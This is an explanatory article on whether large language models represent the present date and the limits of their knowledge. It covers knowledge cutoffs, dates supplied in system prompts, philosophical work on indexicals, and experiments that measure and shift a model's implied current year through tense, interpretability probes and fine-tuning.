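# Can a language model represent "now" and the limits of its knowledge of the future?

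## What would it mean for a language model to have a "now"?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing that ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. People use the model for months or years after that date, and many of their questions depend on the day they ask, such as whether a law is in force or how old a politician is. It is far from obvious that the model represents the present consistently, or that it can distinguish events that happened after its cutoff from events that have not happened yet.

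### How developers make a model

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model processes a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues any text in the same manner. If the text is a newspaper column from 1998, a good continuation is what a columnist would have written in 1998. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the date of each passage and does not single out any passage as the present one.

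Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and continues with stages that reward preferred answers. Information about dates can enter at each step. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) traced this in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. The base model was trained first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, better-selected mix. In phrases of the form "In [year]", the most frequent year was 2008 in the first corpus and 2010 in the second, although the training text ran to December 2023. In the SFT examples, the most frequent year was 2023.

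Developers freeze a language model's weights when training ends. The model that answers a question in October is the same one that answered on the day of release, and conversations don't change its weights. The model also has no clock. It works on text, so the date is missing unless someone writes it in or a search tool supplies it.

In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly that nobody can directly test whether language models are grounded in time, because the models cannot perceive the world or act in it. Instead, they asked models whether one event in a story came before another, and then whether it came after. GPT-4, the best model they tried, gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions in 27 percent of cases, even after seeing worked examples. That figure describes models of 2023, and it measures a skill that doesn't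 require a "now", since a historian can put the battles of a war in order without knowing what year it is today.

### Four dates

People often confuse four things when they discuss what a model "thinks the date is": when a passage of text was written, when the training text ends, when the conversation takes place, and what date the model gives when asked.

The dates that could count as a language model's "now" can be far apart, as with Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic. A passage in its training text might date from 1950 or from the spring of 2026, and "today" in each passage means the day it was written. The training text ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's overview page for developers, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 and will not retire it before 1 September 2027, so a conversation with it can take place two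 months after the cutoff, fourteen months after, or later. The date the model gives as today's is an output like any other, and it may match the day of the conversation, the cutoff, or neither.

A single month describes a model's cutoff only roughly. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 this is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, is often earlier than the stated one.

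Developers know that the date of a conversation has to come from outside the model, so they usually put it in the system prompt, a text that the operator places before the conversation. The prompt for Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System prompts* includes the words "The current date is", followed by a placeholder for software to fill in. The prompt template for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), has one line for the knowledge cutoff, June 2024, and another for the current date.

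Anthropic's published prompts cover its own apps but not its API, the interface programmers use to send text to a model directly, so a programmer who wants the model to have the date must supply it. A conversation can also involve more than one cutoff, because users can switch models midway. Anthropic notes this in the system prompt for Fable 5.1 and warns that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate.

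### The professor and the noon meeting

"Now" and "today", like "I" and "here", are what philosophers call indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, and when and where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001) describes David Kaplan's influential theory, which distinguishes two kinds of meaning in such words, character and content. The character of "now" is the fixed rule that the word refers to the time of the context in which someone uses it. Its content is what the word refers to on a given occasion, for instance 7 October 2026. A model could learn the rule perfectly from the countless examples in its training text, but it would still need information about when the word is being used to get a date from the rule.

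*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), by the philosopher John Perry, gives the standard argument that no amount of knowledge would close the gap. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. When noon comes, he sits motionless in his office, then gets up and goes. He has learned nothing new about the timetable, but he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Replacing "now" with "noon" gives a belief he had held all along, which doesn't explain why he moved. It explains the move only if we add that he believes it is now noon, which brings back the indexical "now". In a later version by Perry, a committee member named Jane glances at her watch and dashes off, but a model with frozen weights has no comparable way to check the time.

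Perry's other example is even closer to the case of a program trained on text. Two lost campers trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They would mark the same sentences as true, so a list of those sentences wouldn't show their disagreement. Similarly, two readers could accept every dated entry in an encyclopedia while one thought the year was 2024 and the other thought it was 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this kind of ignorance to having a complete map without a "you are here" arrow. David Lewis gave the extreme example of two gods who know every fact about their world but don't know which of the two gods they are.

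Dated facts in a text set a lower bound on the present date, which can be no earlier than the last event the text describes. A text that describes events of June 2026, for example, cannot be in use in 2015. But dated facts set no upper bound, and every conversation with Fable 5.1 happens after its cutoff.

Some philosophers also deny that beliefs about one's own position form a special category. They argue that an ordinary description can often replace the indexical. Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library in another of Perry's examples, could find out where he is by learning where the bearded man in the plaid shirt is, provided he knows that he is the only man of that description. The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect. The ordinary fact that would help a model is something like "the conversation in which a user asks about export controls takes place on 7 October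 2026". No training text that ends in June contains that fact, so the model has to get it later, whichever side is right.

Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the state in which he believes it. As time passes, the professor moves from a state he would express as "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and then "the meeting has begun". All three concern the same meeting at the same hour, but the first calls for preparing, the second for moving and the third for apologising. If someone fails to notice that time has passed, these states do not update, and beliefs that were true become false. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years still believing that he is a young man. A language model with frozen weights is in much the same position at the start of every conversation, unless the text it is given supplies the date.

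This suggests that for a model to have a "now", one date would have to govern everything that should depend on it, including the year the model states, the ages it calculates and the tense of its verbs, and all of these would have to change together when the date changed. Stating the right year on request isn't enough, since a calendar also shows the year. Researchers can test whether one date governs all of these without settling whether a model has beliefs in Perry's full sense. Many philosophers and linguists count tense as an indexical too, so van Adrichem and colleagues use the year at which a model's verbs switch from past to present or future as one measure of its present.

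### Three kinds of question

A model should answer without hedging, refer the user to another source, or estimate, depending on where an event falls relative to its knowledge cutoff and the day of the conversation. American export controls provide an example of each case. In these examples, a user is asking Claude Opus 5 in October 2026, and Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026.

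**An event before the cutoff.** The user asks when the US Commerce Department announced its broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The model should answer October 2022 without mentioning its cutoff, which would add nothing. But if the user asks whether those rules are *still* in force, the answer depends on the situation in October 2026, including any changes since May. To answer honestly, the model should say whether the rules were in force at its cutoff, give the cutoff date, and add that they may have changed since.

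A user who has heard that Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 might ask Opus 5 whether that is true. It is true. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with export controls, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Opus 5 could not have learned this from its training text, which ended in May, so Anthropic described the episode in the model's system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his weblog that August. In it, Anthropic states that Claude knows about the events "only from this notice" and instructs the model to confirm them if asked, not to deny the suspension, and to look for newer information when it can search.

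Most post-cutoff events get no such notice. Without one or a search tool, a model could honestly reply that its training text ends in May 2026 and contains no report of a suspension, that the event may well have happened since, and that Anthropic's site would show whether it did. Replying "That did not happen" or "Nobody can know that yet" would be false, though the second mistake is subtler.

Suppose a user asks whether the US government will restrict access to a Claude model again before the end of 2027. The answer doesn't exist yet, so no search can find it, but a well-informed person can still give an estimate with reasons. The government has restricted access once, it reversed itself within three weeks, and a new dispute could start the same way. Even a rough probability is more useful than saying that the future is uncertain, which the user already knows.

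Post-cutoff events are difficult because nothing in the training text distinguishes them from events that are still in the future. An event's status depends on three dates: the training cutoff (*c*), the day of the conversation (*n*), and the day the event happens (*e*). The event is pre-cutoff if *e* is no later than *c*, post-cutoff if *e* falls between *c* and *n*, and still open if *e* is after *n*. The training text gives evidence only about *c*. A text that ends in May 2026 has no record of an event in June 2026 or one in June 2036, and can mention either only as a plan or a prediction. If a model in effect takes *n* to be the same as *c*, everything that happened between the two dates looks like the future.

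Which questions are settled also changes over time, even though the training text stays the same. Whether Fable 5 would stay available through June 2026 was an open question on 11 June, but on 13 June the answer was no. A model can still learn from post-training or its prompt that there is a gap between the end of its training text and the present, and that the gap is probably months long. But it can't learn from its training text what happened during that gap.

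### Scoring a probability, or the lack of one

Researchers judge forecasts on open questions in groups, because a forecaster who gave an event an 80 percent chance was not necessarily wrong if it didn't happen. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

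Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but confident forecasts can still score well. If events happen 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Saying 0.8 beats saying 0.5 as long as the events happen more than 65 percent of the time. Forecasters always get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold, so moving it towards 0.5 for safety makes their expected score worse.

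Calibration alone is a weaker requirement. If half the questions in a set turn out "yes", someone who assigns each one a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will.

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, or stating that the answer is not known. It can be the right response to a question about a post-cutoff event, if the model explains why it is abstaining and says where to find the answer. The Brier formula has no term for abstention, so whoever runs a test must decide how to score it. If the test drops unanswered questions, a forecaster can improve its average score by skipping the hard ones. If the test counts each abstention as a forecast of 0.5, each one receives a score of 0.25.

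## Do models carry a current year inside them?

A base model will most likely continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will" or "is". The year at which the preferred tense changes is one measure of which year the model's language implies as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured it in 13 base models and compared it with the year that models give when asked directly. In finished assistants the two years are nearly the same, but they come from different stages of training, and the group found no shared mechanism behind them.

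### Measuring the year by tense and by question

To find the *associative current year*, the researchers gave a model "In [year] there" for one year after another and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. The associative year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

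p(past | *y*) < p(present or future | *y*).

In each of the 13 models, the five words received more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little of what a model would write.

To calculate a model's *declarative current year*, the researchers took the most probable year after each of ten direct prompts, averaged the ten years and rounded the result. The prompts were unfinished passages for base models, such as "Today, the year is", and instructions and questions for assistants, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

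The exact wording of the tense test matters little. Six other templates, one of them about a magic show, produced the same change of tense with a much wider range of verbs. A harder test put the verb before the year, so that the model could not look up a tense for a year it had already processed. The researchers used twelve pairs of sentences, such as "The economy was strong in [year]" and "The economy is strong in [year]", and compared the probability of each whole sentence. In all six models, both versions became more probable as the year approached the end of the training text, and both dropped sharply after it. The end of the training text is therefore visible in either word order. But both tenses also drop for a simpler reason, since few sentences of any kind mention years that haven't arrived.

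### Thirteen base models

The associative year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the year in which a model's training text ended. It matched exactly for four models, was too early for eight, and was too late for one. The table shows eight of the thirteen models. In the model names, "1B" means one billion weights.

| Model | Training text ends | Month of lowest perplexity | Associative year | Associative year and month |
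|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
| GPT-J-6B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | Jan 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | Jun 2023 | Jun 2019 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dec 2023 | Oct 2018 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2018 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
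| Llama 3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |

The perplexity column comes from an older method, which had an average error of 2.71 years on the same 13 models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity on each month's versions and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

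The comparison makes the tense method look somewhat better than it is, because the two methods measure different things. The perplexity method gave March 2020 for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of texts whose Wikipedia copy dates from that month. It gave 2019 for models trained on RedPajama, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps largely to recent web crawls that still contained old copies of the pages. So the method can correctly identify the version of Wikipedia a model matches best and still give a date years before the training text ends.

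The average error of 0.85 years is not much better than a constant guess would achieve. Five of the 13 models have a 2020 cutoff and eight have a 2023 cutoff, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of 1.15 years. But the associative year also separates the two groups without overlap, which a constant guess can't do. The models with a 2020 cutoff gave 2019 or 2020, and those with a 2023 cutoff gave years from 2021 to 2024.

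Adding a month to the prompt ("In [year] [month] there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years, and OLMo2-7B accounts for more than half of the remaining error. Its tense changed only at January 2029, five years after its training text ended, whereas with the year alone it gave 2024, only one year late. The other twelve models were off by just under five months on average. OLMo2-7B may be an outlier because the measure depends on where the probabilities of past and future tense cross. If the two run close together for several years, a tiny difference between them can move the crossing a long way.

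None of the 13 models has more than 20 billion weights or training text later than 2023. The results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026, which went through far more post-training.

### Where the change of tense comes from

Because the OLMo 2 models' training data are public, the researchers could check whether the change of tense already exists in the text. They built two simple counting models from samples of the data. One counted how often the exact words "In [year] there" came before each verb. The other, looser model counted how often a phrase like "in 2015" appeared anywhere in the same sentence as "was", "were", "is", "are" or "will". Both models give a ratio of past to present and future for every year, so each has its own associative year even though neither contains a neural network.

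The tense changed at a later year in the second stage of OLMo 2's pre-training than in the first. In the first stage's web corpus, it changed at 2020 by the exact-phrase count and at 2017 by the looser count. The models at the end of that stage changed tense at 2021 (1B) and 2022 (7B). In the second stage's selected mix, the tense changed at 2024 by the exact-phrase count and at 2023 by the looser count, and the models moved to 2023 (1B) and 2024 (7B). The associative year stayed steady within each stage, and post-training barely affected it.

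This is good evidence that the training text determines the model's current year, but it comes from only two related models and a single boundary between training stages. Other properties of the data also changed at that boundary, and the researchers did not run the direct test of training a base model on text with altered dates.

Ordinary writing could produce this pattern even if the model doesn't represent the present. Someone writing in 2015 might say "In 2018 there will be an election", and someone writing in 2021 would say "In 2018 there was an election". For any given year, the training text includes sentences written before or during that year and sentences written after it. The tense should change at about the year when the later sentences stop outnumbering the earlier ones. That year would usually fall a little before the training text ends, because people need time to look back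 on a year. This could explain why the change came early in eight of the 13 models.

### Where the stated year comes from

The declarative year, by contrast, settled during supervised fine-tuning. After the second stage of pre-training, the 1B model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and the model assigned its top answers an average probability of only 6 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60 percent. The 7B model also settled on 2023 at this step, and later stages of post-training changed little.

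Some of the early scatter probably has little to do with the year. One of the prompts for base models is "Write a story. Story: The year is", and a story can be set in any year. The assistants received differently worded prompts, so they differ from the base models in prompt wording as well as training.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B base model again on edited examples. They removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data, with no years in it. The model still gave one consistent year, 2021, with a probability of 19 percent. A control model fine-tuned on the unedited examples gave 2023, with a probability of 47.5 percent. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave. When the researchers shifted every year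 in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted with them.

The 2021 answer must come from pre-training, since the fine-tuning examples contained no years, but it matches neither the most frequent year in the pre-training data nor 2023, the year at which the base model's tense changed. If the model used one stored date both to choose a tense and to state the current year, it should have answered 2023 once the years were removed from the examples.

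### Changing the tense from inside

The most detailed experiment looked at what happens inside OLMo2-7B between the year and the verb. The model processes text in 32 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers that later layers build on. The researchers suspected that a single direction in this space carried whatever the model needed to choose a tense. They tested this by transplanting that one component from one sentence to another:

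1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "In 2050, there", and save the activation at the last token of the year.
2. Run it on a base prompt, such as "In 1960, there", and pause at the same layer and token.
3. Replace the component of the base activation along the chosen direction with the source's component, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the verb has changed from "was" to "is" or "will".

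If *w* is a vector of length one in the chosen direction, the new activation is

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*w* · *h*_source − *w* · *h*_base) *w*.

The researchers trained *w* for each layer and token on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, then tested it on 1,024 other pairs. In layers 4 to 22, they found a direction at the last token of the year that controlled the tense.

Several controls make it unlikely that the method would have succeeded regardless of the direction, model or prompts used. Both years called for the same tense in 14 percent of the test pairs, so a swap with no effect would score 14 percent, and a randomly chosen direction scored exactly that. The procedure scored zero in a model with random weights. Transplanting activations from prompts without years, such as "In summary there", failed in most layers and never reached 50 percent.

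But transplants from arithmetic prompts, such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", often changed the tense of the base sentence as a real year would have. The success rate fell from 100 percent at layer 4 to 91 percent at layer 8, 72 percent at layer 16 and 35 percent at layer 22. In the early layers, the direction therefore carries information about any four-digit number that looks like a year, and whether the number is actually a date matters only in later layers.

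The swap experiment replaced the year in the prompt but left unchanged anything the model might compare it with, so two mechanisms could explain the result. The model could store "now is 2023" somewhere and check whether the given year is earlier or later, or it could associate each year directly with its usual tense, without any comparison. Van Adrichem and colleagues favour something like the second mechanism, which they describe as similar to factual recall, with the model retrieving the tense of a year much as it retrieves the capital of a country. To show that a model stores a "now", someone would have to find a separate component that controls where the tense changes for all years at once. The swap experiment didn't look for such a component.

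A year in the prompt also affects which fact a model recalls, and this too requires no present date. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end in "Real Madrid", while the same sentence with 2020 should end in "Juventus". Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied such sentences in four open models with seven to eight billion weights. They blocked the connections that carry information from the year to later tokens, one group of layers at a time, and found that the year's influence follows two routes. In the early and middle layers, the year changes the activation at the person's name. From the middle layers onward, information from the year also reaches the last word of the prompt directly.

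Niwa and colleagues then moved the activation at the player's name from one year's prompt into another's. This raised the score of the club that was right for the source year, lowered the score of the club that was right for the original year, and hardly affected the player's other clubs. The change was largely specific to the person. When they instead applied a general "2020 effect" estimated from other names, it reproduced at most about a quarter of the change. This is evidence against one central date that all of a model's knowledge depends on, at least when the prompt states a year. They did not test prompts that don't state a year.

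The search for a mechanism behind the declarative year was less successful. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, which asked for today's date or the current year, either as a question or as a label for the model to complete. Each prompt began with a few worked examples. They set the output of five consecutive layers to zero at one token at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the first part of the year, such as "202". The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Language models are known to direct a lot of attention to the first token regardless of what it is. Results were similar within each kind of prompt, but the influential tokens and layers differed between kinds.

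The same kind of test on the tense prompts pointed clearly to the early layers at the year and the late layers at the final word, so the method can find a compact mechanism when one exists. Still, silencing whole layers is cruder than swapping a single direction, and a test based on "202" can't distinguish 2020 from 2029. The test could therefore have missed a common pathway for the stated year, if one exists.

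### A timeline, with or without a present

Another way to search for a "now" is to look at how models arrange years relative to one another. They do arrange them in order. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, and found that they lie along a curve. The rank correlation between the true order and the order along the curve was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

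Such a timeline needs no present. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived it from word counts. Suppose that how often two years appear near each other depends only on how common each is and on the gap between them:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) *C*(|*i* − *j*|).

For historical years in Wikipedia this is roughly true, with *C* falling off exponentially as the gap grows. The researchers proved that a simple model trained only on such counts will place the years along a smooth, rippling curve, and they found the same shape inside a large language model. The formula treats all years alike, so no point on the curve is special apart from the two ends, and nothing marks which year is the present.

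In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the much stronger claim that larger models spontaneously establish a "subjective temporal reference point" around 2025. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of a million ratings per model. In a control experiment, they described the same figures as numbers instead of years.

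The idea behind their analysis is the Weber–Fechner law from the psychology of perception, according to which the same difference feels smaller when the quantities are larger. If a model had a present, years far from it should blur together in the same way. The researchers turned each similarity into a distance (one minus the rating) and compared it with a formula that measures years from a reference year *R*. For two years on the same side of *R*,

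*d*(*i*, *j*) = | log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*| |.

If the two years are on opposite sides of *R*, the formula adds the logarithms instead of subtracting them. With *R* = 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69, and the distance between 1815 and 1825 is log 210 − log 200, or about 0.05. The formula makes the recent decade about 14 times as long as the one two centuries ago.

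They compared this formula with two alternatives that have no reference year: the plain difference of logarithms, which treats years as ordinary numbers, and the number of digits one must change to turn one year into the other. The formula with a reference year gave the best fit in six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, but in one of those six it explained less than 4 percent of the variation. In two of the other six models, none of the formulas explained any of the variation. The reference-year formula's lead was modest even where it fit well. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 58 percent of the variation, against 49 percent for plain logarithms.

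In the control experiment, GPT-4o rated the figures as plain numbers, for which no present exists, and the formula centred on 2025 was again the best of the three. It explained 65 percent of the variation, compared with 54 percent when the model rated the figures as years. At least for GPT-4o, then, a good fit can't be a sign of a subjective present.

Li and colleagues set the reference year to 2025 by hand, arguing that a freely fitted year would mix up temporal, numerical and other properties. In a separate estimate that didn't fix the year, they looked for the stretch of the timeline where a model rated neighbouring years as least similar. They found a reasonably clear point in only five of the 12 models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These years are recent, but their spread makes this estimate much less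 precise than the tense measure. By that measure, the smaller Llama 3.1 model in the table above changed tense at 2022, and its training text ran to December 2023.

### Neurons that respond to years

The same study looked for "temporal neurons" in the ten open models. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. The researchers gave each model the numbers from 1525 to 2524, labelled either "Year" or "Number", and selected the neurons whose output was much higher with the "Year" label, and higher for more than 95 percent of the years. These neurons were mostly in the middle and late layers, and typically made up between 0.67 and 1.71 percent of the neurons in the relevant parts of the network.

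The researchers then averaged the outputs of the thousand neurons with the strongest preference for years. In several models, the average was lowest at one particular year and rose on both sides of it, and the dip was sharper in larger models. To describe the shape, they fitted the curve

output = α log|2025 − *x*| + β

to each layer, where *x* is the year. The closest match they reported was in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, where the curve explained about 76 percent of the variation for past years. The fits again assume 2025 from the start, and for each model the researchers showed the layer where the curve worked best. They also did not change the neurons' output to see whether the similarity ratings would change. So the neurons go along with the pattern, but nobody has shown that they cause it.

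A simpler explanation for much of this is that models may distinguish best between the years people have written about in most detail. Those would be recent years whether or not the model had any sense of the present. Li and colleagues offered part of this explanation. They ran the years through three embedding models, which convert text into vectors for tasks such as search, and found similar crowding of the distant past and the future. The formula with 2025 fitted best in two of the three. They suggested that future years look alike because the training text contains few distinct events for them, and the same reasoning applies to the remote past. This would also explain estimates as early as 2010 to 2012. The most frequent years in OLMo 2's pre-training data, 2008 and 2010, would be consistent with it, although those estimates came from different models.

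A follow-up study, *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference* (2025), did find a clear peak at "now", but each prompt stated the current time, such as 1905. Zhang and Rayz gave four models short histories from Wikipedia, with the names and events replaced by placeholders, and asked them to rate how close an event was to the stated time on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings were highest for events at that time and fell for earlier and later events, more steeply for later ones. For events more than about 50 years away, the models' ratings diverged, and two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 mini, sometimes rated very distant events as close.

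This shows that a model can use a current year it is given, at least to judge distances in time of up to a few decades. It doesn't show which year the model would assume if it weren't given one. A program that subtracted one year from the other would produce the same peak.

### A statistic of old text, or a belief?

The tense measure remains the best candidate for a built-in "now". The training text can contain very few sentences that begin "In 3127 there", yet OLMo2-7B chooses tenses sensibly over a wide range of years, and one direction in its activations is enough to switch between them. The model has not just memorised how often each tense appears with each year, but has compressed those counts into something more like a rule. Such a rule is still far from a belief that it is now 2023, because that belief should also affect how the model handles questions that mention no year.

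Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in two ways on the 1B and 7B models of OLMo 2, before and after fine-tuning. They first replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Olympics took place in 2026, after the training text ended. All four versions favored the past tense for every event tested, including the Los Angeles Olympics of 2028. This result is weaker than it looks, because a sentence that starts with "During" and a famous event usually continues in the past tense, and the wording may have overwhelmed any effect of the date.

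In the other test, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4 percent of the time. In 81 percent of cases they gave an older answer that had once been correct, and in the rest they gave one that had never been correct. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions, and the years implied by their remaining answers were closer to 2023 but still inconsistent.

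The same base models that change tense at 2023 or 2024 name "most recent" winners from years earlier. A person who believed it was 2023 might not know the latest prizewinner, but would not usually be so far out of date on nearly everything. The statistical explanation accounts for both results. Every Olympic host was called "the most recent" in the text of its time, and older hosts have had longer to accumulate such mentions. For a phrase like "In 2016 there", however, text written after 2016 favors the past tense.

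Models contain at least one other signal related to time, the order of their own training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence, using made-up names so that nothing from earlier training could help. The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier using only the activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for names the classifier had not been trained on. With extra fine-tuning, the model itself could state the training stage of a name about 80 percent of the time.

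In principle, a signal like this could help a model decide which of two conflicting facts is newer. But it tracks when the model last trained on something, which may differ from when the thing happened. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. By this measure, if a model trained last on a history of Rome, those ancient events would appear to be the most recent.

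After fine-tuning, the year implied by the OLMo 2 models' use of tense and the year they state are both 2023 or close to it. This agreement is weak evidence that the models store a single date, because the pre-training text and the fine-tuning examples came from about the same time and would have produced the agreement even without one. A better test is to change one of the two years and see whether the other changes too.

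## Can a model's "now" be moved by telling it the date?

Telling a language model the date can change the year it states with almost no effect on its choice of tense. In the most direct test so far, van Adrichem and colleagues put 351 years into a small model's system prompt, one at a time. The model repeated the year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year at which its verbs changed tense matched the prompt in only 1.7 percent. Success is harder to judge when the aim is to move a model back in time, because a model told to ignore everything after 2022 may stop mentioning later events but still use its knowledge of them.

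### Writing dates into the training text

Ordinary training discards a document's date, so a model may read in one place that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and in another that he plays for the Lakers, with no sign of when each was true. An early remedy was to add the date to the training text. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) further trained T5, an early Google model that fills gaps in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. The model therefore learned P(*y* | *x*, *t*), the probability of the missing words *y* given the surrounding text *x* and the year *t*, rather than the usual P(*y* | *x*).

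The researchers also trained a second model on the same articles without labels. They tested both models on thousands of statements whose correct completion depends on the year, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the right answer. For 2010 to 2018, the labelled model scored slightly higher, at 29.6 against 28.1. For example, it correctly named David Cameron as the head of the British government in 2011, while the unlabelled model, which had no year to go by, named Theresa May. Only about 4 percent of the sentences in the articles mention a year from that period, so the labels supplied a rough date for nearly all the rest.

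Labels also reduced the training needed to bring a model up to date. Dhingra and colleagues trained the labelled model for 10,000 more steps on an equal mix of articles from 2019 and from earlier years. It then did as well as a labelled model trained for 300,000 steps on all the years. The unlabelled model also learned the new material, but got worse on the old.

More training on dated text can therefore move a model's knowledge forward. The operator of a finished assistant usually wants to set the date for one conversation with a line in the prompt, which takes less work.

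### Aiming for 2058

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried prompting, fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights on OLMo2-1B. They wanted to move both its declarative year, the one it states, and its associative year, the one at which its tense changes. These are the results for a target of 2058:

| Method | Declarative year | Associative year | Tense error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 2058 | 2030 | 0.62 |
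| Date in system prompt, fine-tuned with a date line | 2058 | 2030 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years | 2058 | 2050 | 1.52 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declarative year | 2058 | 2022 | 0.75 |
| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | 2023 | 2060 | 0.05 |

The prompt was a single sentence, such as "The current year is 2058." Across 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave exactly the right year about half the time, with an average error of 6.8 years. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy with "The current year is 2023" in front of the examples. This copy reached 94.6 percent accuracy, with an average error of less than half a year. Its training examples included only 2023 in that line, but it learned to use whatever year appeared there.

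The prompt hardly affected the model's tense. For every target year, in both copies, the tense changed somewhere between 2019 and 2030. The 1.7 percent success rate is six of 351 target years. A model unaffected by the prompt would still have got one right, the year it started from.

To shift the years in the fine-tuning examples, the researchers added 35 to every number that looked like a year, so that 2023 became 2058. This seems the best compromise in the table, with the right declarative year and an associative year only eight years early. The last column gives a different picture. It measures how much probability the model gives to the correct tense, which is the past for years before the target and the present or future from the target on:

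error = −average over all years of log p(correct tense).

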